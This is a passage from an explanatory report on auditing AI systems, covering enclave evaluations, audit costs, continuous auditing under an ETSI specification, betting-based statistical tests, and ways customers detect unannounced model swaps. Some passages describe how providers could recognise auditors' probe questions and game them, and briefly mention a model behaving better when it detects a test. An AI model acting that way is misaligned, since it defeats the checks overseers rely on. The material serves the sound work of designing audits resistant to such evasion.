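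The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI and Google first approved the code that would run in Google's enclave, and the hardware confirmed that the enclave was running that code. The encrypted test questions and model weights then entered the enclave. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software, and its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the software managed the approvals.

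Google DeepMind (2026) presents the pilot as a remedy for contamination, which occurs when a model was trained on the test questions. The pilot went further than an earlier trial of the software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used only small systems that were not in commercial use. But AVERI and the Singapore institute tested only the model's answers, not its internals or the company's conduct. An enclave can keep an auditor's questions secret, but it cannot show whether another version of the model is running elsewhere.

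### What deeper audits cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to. Staff would also have to spend time answering auditors' questions.

The assessors have less money. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about AI assurance, notes that outside evaluators often have tight resources and limited visibility. The credits stolen from METR were worth as much as the top estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. METR had them only because a developer donated them. An audit contract could instead guarantee computing power from the start.

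Automation may lower the price of repeated audits, though Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to spend some of the savings on more thorough tests. *Expanding External Access* suggests limiting the deepest access to certain cases, such as a model with a sudden jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. That would save money and expose fewer secrets, but someone, at present usually the developer, has to recognise the jump before the deeper audit begins.

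## How continuous auditing works

Even a thorough audit may be out of date a week later if the developer changes the system. Continuous auditing is meant to show whether the audit's conclusion still holds.

### From accounting to AI

Accountants traditionally audited past transactions in cycles, for example once a month. According to Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki's *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Groomer and Murthy introduced continuous auditing in 1989, and Vasarhelyi and Halper added a monitoring layer for auditors in 1991. In a purchasing system, for instance, a program could compare each new invoice with earlier ones and alert an auditor the same day to a possible double payment. Under a 1999 definition from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, independent auditors issue their reports at the same time as the events they cover, or shortly afterwards.

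According to earlier work cited by Minkkinen and colleagues, continuous auditing reduces risk and fraud attempts, delivers information sooner and frees auditors from routine tasks. They give no figures for these benefits, so this is weak evidence that the method works even in accounting. AI is also harder to audit this way, because people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was misleading, whereas a double payment is an error under any company's rules.

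Continuous monitoring can use the same software as continuous auditing, but its results go only to managers. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from guidance by the Institute of Internal Auditors.

### From a requirement to a decision

In January 2026 ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards bodies, published a procedure for this kind of audit. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) includes an invented company whose AI assistant summarises support tickets and drafts replies. The assistant might copy a customer's name, email address or phone number into a summary or a log. The company checks for this in five steps:

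1. It turns the legal duty to protect personal data into a quantity, the share of answers and log entries in which a scanner finds such data in readable form.
2. It sets a limit of 0.5% and records why it considers that acceptable.
3. It keeps the assistant's logs and a sample of its answers.
4. The scanner searches them every week and whenever the company releases a new version. One part looks for names, and another looks for patterns such as email addresses.
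5. Software compares the result with the limit. The example report gives 0.3%, so the assistant passes.

The company's engineers chose 0.5% because scanners raise false alarms, which makes a limit of zero impractical. In a month with 100,000 answers and log entries, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 300 flagged items. Automation applies the limit consistently but cannot show that 0.5% is a good limit.

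A second invented system, which forecasts sales for an online shop, fails its check. An index of how far recent data has moved from the training data reaches 0.27 and stays above its limit of 0.20 for three days. The software marks the system "non-conformant (temporary)" and records a plan to retrain it within eight days. A person should find out why the index rose before retraining the system. Shoppers may have changed their habits, but a broken data feed could also raise the index, and retraining on broken data would make the forecasts worse.

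After the investigation, someone has to renew, restrict or withdraw the audit's conclusion. ETSI lets the assessor issue, adjust or revoke a "conformity status". Where the possible harm is serious, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems throughout their use, requires a company that restricts a system to also add a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter, and show that it stops the harm from reaching people. If the support assistant leaks personal data, for example, offering it to only a tenth of customers would reduce the number of leaks, but each of those customers would still face the same risk.

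### What the logs must contain

These steps work only if the company saved the right data. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub, chosen because their code or discussions showed some concern for responsible AI. They counted 5,733 calls to software libraries for privacy, fairness, explainability and security. Privacy accounted for 89.3% of the calls and fairness for 2.1%.

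Developers routinely log how accurate a model is, but the study found that they did not log measures such as the gap in a model's results between groups, or the settings that determine how well it protects privacy. Since the researchers had selected projects that showed an interest in these matters, other public projects may log even less. Companies' private systems may differ. The researchers also asked practitioners about a proposed list of things to log. Those who replied found it relevant, but only 22 people replied, 0.8% of those invited.

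In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) suggest deciding on the audit questions first and then collecting the records needed to answer them. They worked with two industrial projects. In one, a government agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits. Its staff wanted to track the system's confidence in each type of fact over time, so the logs had to include confidence scores and users' corrections. In the other, several small health companies stored patients' data on a shared platform. One of the auditors' questions was whether the platform had checked patients' consent before a study used their data.

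The records came from different programs in different formats, so both projects needed software to collect and combine them automatically. Auditors without technical training also needed ready-made queries. Waltersdorfer and colleagues knew of no set of tools that did all this. Common tools for managing machine-learning models could collect standard records, but were weaker at selecting the records needed for a particular audit.

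Logs should almost always record the exact version of the model that produced each answer. Otherwise, an auditor who sees a change in behaviour may not be able to tell whether the model changed or only its users and their questions did.

### Who does what under the European specification

ETSI assigns most of the work to the auditee, normally the company that provides the AI system. The auditee chooses the requirements, turns them into measurements, sets the limits, runs the software and supplies the evidence. An "auditing party" then judges the results. The specification allows three arrangements.

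| Arrangement | Who judges the evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider records its own conformity status |
| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | The outside body gives an opinion or report |
| Certification | An accredited certifier, which may use evidence from either of the other arrangements | The certifier issues, keeps or revokes a certificate |

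Self-assessment is closer to continuous monitoring than to continuous auditing unless a separate internal audit unit judges the results, although ETSI calls all three arrangements continuous auditing. In the other two, the outside body can receive evidence automatically through a secure connection. ETSI describes a "living certificate", which a certifier's software could renew or revoke as new data arrives. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certifier for applying the decision rules correctly.

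Many AI products contain a model from another company, so ETSI lets one company's assessment include a supplier's. For example, the maker of a medical chatbot could have its software retrieve the model's current conformity status from the supplier, and a failure by the model would appear in the chatbot's own assessment. This works only if the supplier runs such checks and shares the results.

ETSI (2026) announced the specification as support for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. The Act does not require continuous auditing in this form. The document is a technical specification, not a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act.

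### How often to check

Running every test all the time would be expensive, and some evidence changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes.

| What the claim concerns | When to check | Example for a customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security and the handling of incidents | Once or twice a year | Can staff delay a release if they find a fault? |
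| Training runs, releases, later changes to the model, and incidents | At each event | Did the new version pass its tests before release? |
| The live system's behaviour and settings, and how people use it | Continuously, with automatic alerts | Do answers contain personal data this week? |

They add that risk and the desired level of assurance should also affect the schedule. Srivastava gives more weight to consequences. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, the system stays in the top two of four monitoring tiers, even when tests have shown that its safeguards work. A stable system that controls medical equipment would therefore be monitored more closely than a film recommender that changes daily.

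Reassessment after particular events is especially important for agents, AI systems that take actions with tools. An agent can gain new powers without any change to its model, for example when an engineer connects it to a payment system. Srivastava therefore counts changes to tools, permissions, memory, data, the model and its instructions as possible triggers. The reassessment should cover everything the agent did, because an agent can take a forbidden step and still reach the correct result, such as by opening another customer's file before refunding the right amount.

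*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds a trigger from outside the system. If researchers publish a new way to attack AI models, an earlier finding that a system resists attack becomes less reliable, even if the system has not changed. The paper recommends combining such triggers with scheduled reviews.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that outside assessors depend on developers to tell them when a trigger has occurred, and lists unannounced spot checks as another option. A developer can also describe each change as too small to matter. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a model used inside a company could gain substantial abilities through a series of such changes without ever triggering a reassessment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change should require a new certificate.

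### A customer-service model updated twice a month

Suppose a shop uses an assistant like the one in ETSI's example, but lets it refund customers up to €100. The shop rewrites the assistant's instructions on the 1st of each month and installs a new version of the model on the 15th. A yearly audit would cover a combination of model and instructions that customers use for about two weeks.

Repeating the whole audit after each update would waste effort, since some findings have little to do with the model. Srivastava proposes recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. The size of a change then determines what happens to the evidence.

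| Change to a part of the system | If the dependence is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

Evidence marked "review" needs a person to confirm that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support continued use until a deadline, but cannot justify giving the system more authority. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports the finding, which becomes unresolved until someone tests it again. If the shop's approval to use the assistant relied on that evidence, whoever gave the approval has to reconsider it.

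If the new instructions are a minor change and the new model is a major one, the shop's four findings would be affected as follows.

| Finding | Depends on | After the new instructions | After the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data appears in at most 0.5% of answers | Instructions and model, both critical | Retest | Invalid |
| Answers are as accurate in Polish as in English | Instructions, relevant; model, critical | Review | Invalid |
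| The payment server refuses refunds above €100 | Payment software, critical; model, peripheral | No effect | Review |
| Staff answer complaints within a day | Number of staff, critical | No effect | No effect |

The refund limit still holds when the model changes because the payment server enforces it, whatever the model writes. The findings about the old model's answers don't carry over, so the shop should test the new model before customers use it. The shop would run three tests and two reviews each month, or 36 tests and 24 reviews a year. A full audit after each update would take eight tests, or 96 a year.

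The last row shows a weakness in the rules. If the new model handles complaints badly, more customers will ask for a human and staff will take longer to reply. The rules miss this problem because nobody listed the model as something this finding depends on. A live measurement of reply times would detect it.

The shop could also label each rewrite of the instructions "very small", which would trigger a review of the privacy finding but never a retest. After a year, the instructions might have little in common with the ones the auditor tested. Srivastava's rules do not address how small changes add up, and the proposal leaves each organisation to set its own limit. An auditor could reduce the problem by comparing every update with the last fully tested version, not the one just before it.

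### What updates did to a real set of findings

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated the same audit over 13 months. Language models read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The study used 248,400 requests to models from five companies.

Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the gap had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. It no longer favored founders with French names over those with White American names. Together, the nine effects in the audit had changed by more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the strictest test. The study is therefore stronger evidence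 of a change in the overall pattern than of a change in any one bias.

The replacements for the retired models also favoured elite universities, sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 percentage points more often but gave them about €9,000 more. An automatic check that measured only investment size would have reported an improvement. The two models were tested a year apart, so the replacement may not explain the whole difference.

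In this case, the direction of the finding changed less across the updates than its size or form. That would not be enough for an audit that depends on a number, such as a minimum impact ratio for a hiring tool. The preference for elite universities is also not necessarily unfair, and other kinds of bias may be less persistent.

Facchini's results also expose a problem for companies that rent a model, because they don't make the updates and may not learn of them. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and in the two cases that Facchini could check, they missed their own deadlines. Facchini wants re-audits whenever a model changes, a duty on providers to announce changes, and a version record with every answer. The study's 2025 data lacked such a record, so Facchini had to rely on the original program code as evidence that GPT-4.1 had produced the earlier answers.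 Until providers disclose more, a customer could send the model the same test questions every day and look for changes in the answers.

### What automatic checks miss

Critics can object that continuous auditing covers only what software can measure. ETSI's specification, for example, is limited to requirements that a company can turn into metrics. It would be hard to include questions such as whether a system should exist or whether staff feel able to report a fault. At the Dutch student-grant agency DUO, much of the bias entered when officials chose whom to visit, so a live check on the algorithm's risk scores would have missed that bias.

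Minkkinen and colleagues expect automatic checks to leave auditors more time for questions that need judgement. Brundage and colleagues keep periodic reviews for governance and culture. But a company might use passing results from the automatic checks as a reason to cut those reviews. An audit contract could prevent this by fixing the number and scope of the reviews in advance.

The auditee also controls the logs. A company could leave out unfavourable conversations, and the software would calculate a flawless result from the rest. ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of its evidence, but this helps only if someone discovers the omission. Auditors could pose as ordinary customers, send the assistant questions and later look for them in the logs. This would expose crude deletion, but a company that can recognise the auditors' questions could keep those and delete other conversations.

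Logs create a privacy problem. The conversations that ETSI's scanner searches may contain the data it is meant to protect, and the example company keeps its evidence for 180 days. Waltersdorfer and colleagues advise against recording everything possible, partly for this reason. A company could send the auditor only totals and a few examples with the names removed, but the auditor would then find it harder to check whether the scanner had worked.

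### Who audits the audit software

The scanner can also fail, and the part that finds names uses machine learning. If the scanner detected only half of the leaks and raised no false alarms, the reported rate of 0.3% would mean a true rate of 0.6%, which is above the limit, and the company would wrongly pass. ETSI requires companies to document the uncertainty in their measurements, including any that comes from AI inside the tool.

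People can test the scanner directly, which avoids an endless chain of programs that each need checking. An auditor can plant 200 fake phone numbers and names in the logs and count how many the scanner finds, or read a random sample of the logs by hand. Srivastava proposes similar tests of human reviewers, in which someone plants errors in their normal workload and measures how many they catch. The auditor should repeat the scanner tests after major updates, since a new model might write phone numbers as words, which a scanner that looks for digits would miss.

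Checking the software against a sample labelled by people works well enough for phone numbers, which people recognise easily. It works less well when people can't reliably judge the answer, for example when the software looks for subtle errors in specialist medical advice. The auditor then needs experts to label the sample, and their disagreements limit how accurate the check can be.

### An auditor inside daily operations

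Continuous auditing needs constant access to the system, so Minkkinen and colleagues consider it most relevant to internal auditors. They expect this could change as the market for outside audits develops. An outside auditor could receive the data through a connection like the one ETSI describes, but would still have frequent contact with the company's engineers.

Frequent contact can weaken an auditor's independence. An auditor who helps engineers choose a limit, advises them on an alert and then approves the repair is partly judging their own work. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid them from advising the clients they certify, and a similar rule would suit continuous audits. ETSI's specification requires the auditing party to remain objective but also has it give feedback on the measurements, so a contract would need to separate criticism from design. For example, the auditor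 could reject a limit as too loose but leave the company to propose and justify a new one.

### Evidence from AI systems

In 2022, Minkkinen and colleagues scored published AI audit tools and frameworks on six criteria, such as whether they collected data automatically and applied criteria set in advance. Few were directly suitable for continuous auditing, though ETSI's specification has since filled part of the gap. Waltersdorfer and colleagues have built part of their design as a prototype, which is evidence that the record-keeping is feasible. They used their two projects to work out what such a tool needs and did not measure whether it prevented harm.

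Srivastava states that nobody has validated the *R-BED* proposals and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. ETSI's two examples are invented. Facchini's audit is the most direct evidence that conclusions about AI models go out of date, but it did not test whether continuous auditing leads anyone to fix a fault sooner.

Researchers could compare continuous and yearly audits by assigning comparable systems to each. They could plant the same faults in test copies of both groups, so that nobody would be harmed, and record how long each fault lasted, how many false alarms staff had to investigate, and whether anyone acted on the real alarms.

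## Statistical tests for systems that keep changing

An automated check gives a slightly different number every week even if the system stays the same, so auditors need a rule for telling real changes from chance. The usual rules assume a single test, but this check is repeated weekly.

Suppose an auditor picks 299 replies at random from the shop's customer-service assistant, grades them and finds no failures. The auditor can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, by the same calculation as for the 300 failed attacks on a developer's safeguards. This result applies only to the version that wrote the replies and the mix of requests that customers sent at the time. The shop updates its assistant 24 times a year, so repeating the test for every version would take 7,176 graded replies a year. Even without an update, the failure rate could rise if more customers asked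 about something the assistant handles badly.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of raising an alarm about a system that is within its limit. If an auditor runs 52 independent weekly tests on a system that stays exactly at its limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Testing all the data collected so far each week doesn't solve the problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that an auditor who keeps checking this way is certain to reject a sound system eventually.

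The auditor could bring the chance of a false alarm over the year back to about 5% by allowing each weekly test only a 0.1% chance. But a single week would then have to look very bad to trigger an alarm, and the tests would never combine weaker evidence from several bad weeks.

### A score that auditors can check at any time

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that avoids this problem. An imaginary sceptic starts with €1 and, before each result arrives, bets that the system is breaking its limit. The sceptic's balance is the running score *K*, and each result multiplies it by a payoff *S*, so *K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × *S*ₜ. The auditor must set the payoffs before seeing the result, and they can't be negative. If the system is within its limit, the payoffs must average no more than 1, so the sceptic can't expect to make money by betting against it.

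Ville's inequality (1939) then limits false alarms. If a system is within its limit, the probability that *K*ₜ ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the auditor watches. To see why, suppose the sceptic had a 10% chance of turning €1 into €20 and always stopped on reaching €20. The account would then be worth at least €2 on average, but bets that are fair or worse cannot turn €1 into €2 on average. The auditor can therefore check the score after every reply, stop when the budget runs out or carry on for years.

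Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and the auditor wants to detect a rate of 2%. The payoff for each result is its probability at 2% divided by its probability at 1%. A failure doubles the score (0.02/0.01 = 2), and a success lowers it by about 1% (0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99). If the true rate is 1%, the average payoff is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. Five failures in the first 100 replies would bring the score to 12.2. A failure on the next reply would double it to 24.4 and set off the alarm.

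Because the score grows by multiplication, an auditor can estimate the time to an alarm from the average growth of its logarithm. At a true failure rate of 2%, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.02 ln 2 + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.003914 per reply. The alarm sounds when it reaches ln 20 ≈ 2.996, which takes roughly 765 replies. The actual average number of replies is somewhat higher, because the last failure usually carries the score past 20. An auditor who grades 100 replies a week would wait about eight weeks.

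| True failure rate | What usually happens to the score | Approximate average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | It shrinks | At most a 5% chance of any alarm |
| 1.2% | It shrinks | The alarm may never sound |
| 2% | It grows slowly | 765 replies |
| 3% | It grows faster | 270 replies |
| 5% | It grows quickly | 120 replies |

If the true rate is between 1% and about 1.44%, the system exceeds its limit but the score still tends to shrink, so the absence of an alarm does not prove compliance. Zhou and colleagues reduce this weakness by replacing the fixed 2% with an estimate from earlier results. The guarantee still holds because the auditor sets each bet before seeing the next result.

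A long period of good behaviour can also delay the alarm. If the assistant fails five times in its first 1,000 replies, the score falls to about 0.0013. If the failure rate then jumps to 2%, the alarm takes about 2,460 more replies instead of 765. To reduce this delay, the auditor can open a new account every month. If the original €1 is split equally among 12 monthly accounts, the auditor can add up their balances and keep the same guarantee. An account opened just as the rate jumped would have to grow 240-fold to trigger the alarm on its own, which takes about 1,400 replies.

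Zhou and colleagues use restarts of this kind, as does *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors models that predict loan defaults. Its test is based on which loans default, given the month's total, so a general rise in defaults does not by itself count against the model.

### Betting on unequal treatment

Chugg and colleagues' test compares two groups. Each round uses two decisions, one about a member of each group, and the payoff is 1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁), where *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the decisions and λ is the size of the bet.

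Suppose λ is 0.2 and the hiring tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, as before. The score rises by 20% when the tool advances only the man in a pair, falls by 20% when it advances only the woman, and stays the same when it treats both alike. An alarm would take about 290 pairs on average, but the 200 men and 200 women in the earlier example make only 200 pairs. Halving the gap between the groups would roughly quadruple the number of pairs needed. In the actual method, λ starts at zero and adjusts to past results, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which group is worse off.

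The researchers tried the betting method on stored data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. They compared it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Repeating the permutation test without correction caused far too many false alarms, and correcting for the repetition made the test slower than the betting method. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the betting method detected the change while keeping false alarms within the guaranteed rate.

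### Detecting a model change from outside

Customers who use a model through a programming interface (API) can watch for unannounced changes by sending it the same questions every day. But a language model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so one different answer is weak evidence of a change.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers at once, one set from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service. The auditor counts how often the answers match, position by position. If answers from different sets match less often than answers from the same set, the models probably differ. Shuffling the answers between the sets shows how large a difference chance would produce. The auditor can also use the service's earlier answers as the trusted set.

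With an average of ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the model to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that the researchers shared no results with the companies before publication.

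Even $1 adds up if an auditor checks hundreds of services every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or part of a word) and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the token alone. Checking one service hourly would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace supplied the probabilities.

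They watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms per service each year, so they counted only jumps far outside a service's normal variation. This cut-off is practical but has no guarantee like Ville's. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, none confirmed one, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

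*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. The method sets the service to its least random mode and searches for inputs that still produce more than one first word. On these inputs the model is almost evenly split between two words, so even a small change to the model can alter which word it favours. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method. Over 23 days it detected lasting changes in eight of 53 services. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

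Resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models could secretly substitute cheaper ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by repeatedly asking a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, and 250 requests were usually enough to distinguish any two of 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. But it sometimes also flagged harmless changes to a service's settings.

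A change to an approved model is not necessarily harmful, so it matters more to the auditor whether the audited behaviour has shifted. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that uses betting to compare the approved model's scores, for example for toxic language, with those of the current version. The auditor can set a tolerance so that small shifts do not count. The researchers gradually removed the safety training from three small models. With the tolerance at zero, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, usually after hundreds of prompts, and raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. The auditor needs continued access to the approved model or a stored set of its answers.

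### Unrepresentative samples and unreliable graders

All these guarantees concern the replies in the sample. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers write in Polish, but half of the auditor's sample is Polish. If the assistant fails in 6% of Polish replies and 1% of others, the failure rate in the sample will be 3.5%, although the rate across all customers is 1.5%. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result by its share of real use divided by its share of the sample. Polish replies would get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives the correct 1.5%. Weighting makes the test slower, and it can't help with customers whom the auditor never samples.

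The auditor also has to know the real mix of requests, which may be changing. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor a system's error rate on incoming data, with few assumptions about how that data may change. An auditor can therefore monitor errors on live requests without predicting the mix, provided someone can grade the results.

Grading errors can be as large as the failure rate. If an automated grader misses 20% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies, a system that fails in exactly 1% of replies would appear to fail in 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.79% of them. The betting score would eventually reach 20, even though the system had not broken its limit. If people label a random sample, the auditor can estimate both error rates and correct the result, although any errors in those estimates will affect the corrected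 rate. For a reported rate *q*, a miss rate *m* and a false-flag rate *f*, the true rate is (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*), which here gives 0.0079/0.79 = 1%.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should include uncertainty about their own measurements in the result, especially when one AI system grades another. It sets a research agenda and does not test a procedure for doing this.

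### Failures too rare to count

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million replies would take about three million replies with no failures. A service that answers a million requests a day could still have such a failure about once a day. If one failure could be catastrophic, the auditor shouldn't wait for a score to reach 20.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 replies to each. To estimate such risks with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the original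 model was to write it compared with the altered one. For example, if the altered model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each of those is a thousand times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.01%. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's internals, and the results depend on an automated judge of what is harmful.

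For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones, much as six successive one-in-ten chances make one in a million. It targets rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast bad behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests. Both approaches assume that the pattern in the observed cases continues into the unobserved ones, which is hardest to check for the rarest failures.

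### Many measures at once

An auditor who watches 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With betting, the auditor can split the initial €1 among 20 accounts, one for each measure, and raise an alarm only when an account has grown 400-fold. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% but doubles the average wait in the 2% example to about 1,530 replies.

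Zhou and colleagues avoid splitting the stake when the measures are all success rates for different groups of cases. They test a single claim, that every group above a certain size meets the standard, and let the auditor choose which group to bet against next. They tried this on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Their software learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer graded notes than methods that fixed the sampling in advance.

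A pass is harder to interpret when auditors can choose what to test. In simulations, auditors with poor search strategies often passed systems that had a serious weakness. A pass means that the auditor's search did not find a failing group, which is reassuring only if the search was strong.

### When the auditee recognises the questions

A provider could spot the letter "x" arriving every hour and answer it with the old model while giving customers the new one. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller could do the same with their questions about numbers and colours. Their test gives extra weight to those that show the largest differences, so it can still work if the reseller recognises only some of the questions. In simulations, they could also estimate the share of requests sent to a substitute model, but only if the reseller chose those requests at random.

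Providers can also make such tests more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI set a 16-token minimum on output from its GPT-4.1 models on one marketplace, which blocked single-token checks there. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team reported the change but did not establish why OpenAI made it.

Auditors can make their questions harder to recognise by using ordinary tasks. Gao and colleagues designed their test so that customers can run it on their own prompts, which a provider would struggle to distinguish from normal use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three unofficial resellers and found that their answers differed from the official models' answers. It warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service, because the test covers only the answers the auditor collected. The same caution applies to a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

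## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even with a good statistical test, the auditor must decide which replies to sample, how to grade them and what to do about missing data. In most audit markets the auditee hires the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. An auditor who makes these choices strictly may lose the client.

### How findings become biased without fraud

Suppose a company promises that its chatbot gives misleading answers in at most 1% of replies. Three honest auditors read the same sample and find rates of 0.8%, 1.1% and 1.4%, because they disagree about when an incomplete answer counts as misleading. If the company knows how strict each auditor is, it will hire the first, and the public will see only the 0.8% figure. As companies keep choosing this way, strict auditors gradually lose business.

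*Outsider Oversight* cites studies of car inspections in which owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones, and were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. Some of an auditor's bias may also be unconscious. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

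### An experiment with 473 factories

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the auditee loses control over the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

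Plants paid about $480 for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
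- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

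The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
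| Audit readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The first row shows the main result. Under the old system, 56% of the backcheck readings met the legal limit, but auditors reported that about 84% did. The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80% but did not eliminate it, since auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

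Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from firms that were already more honest joining the new system.

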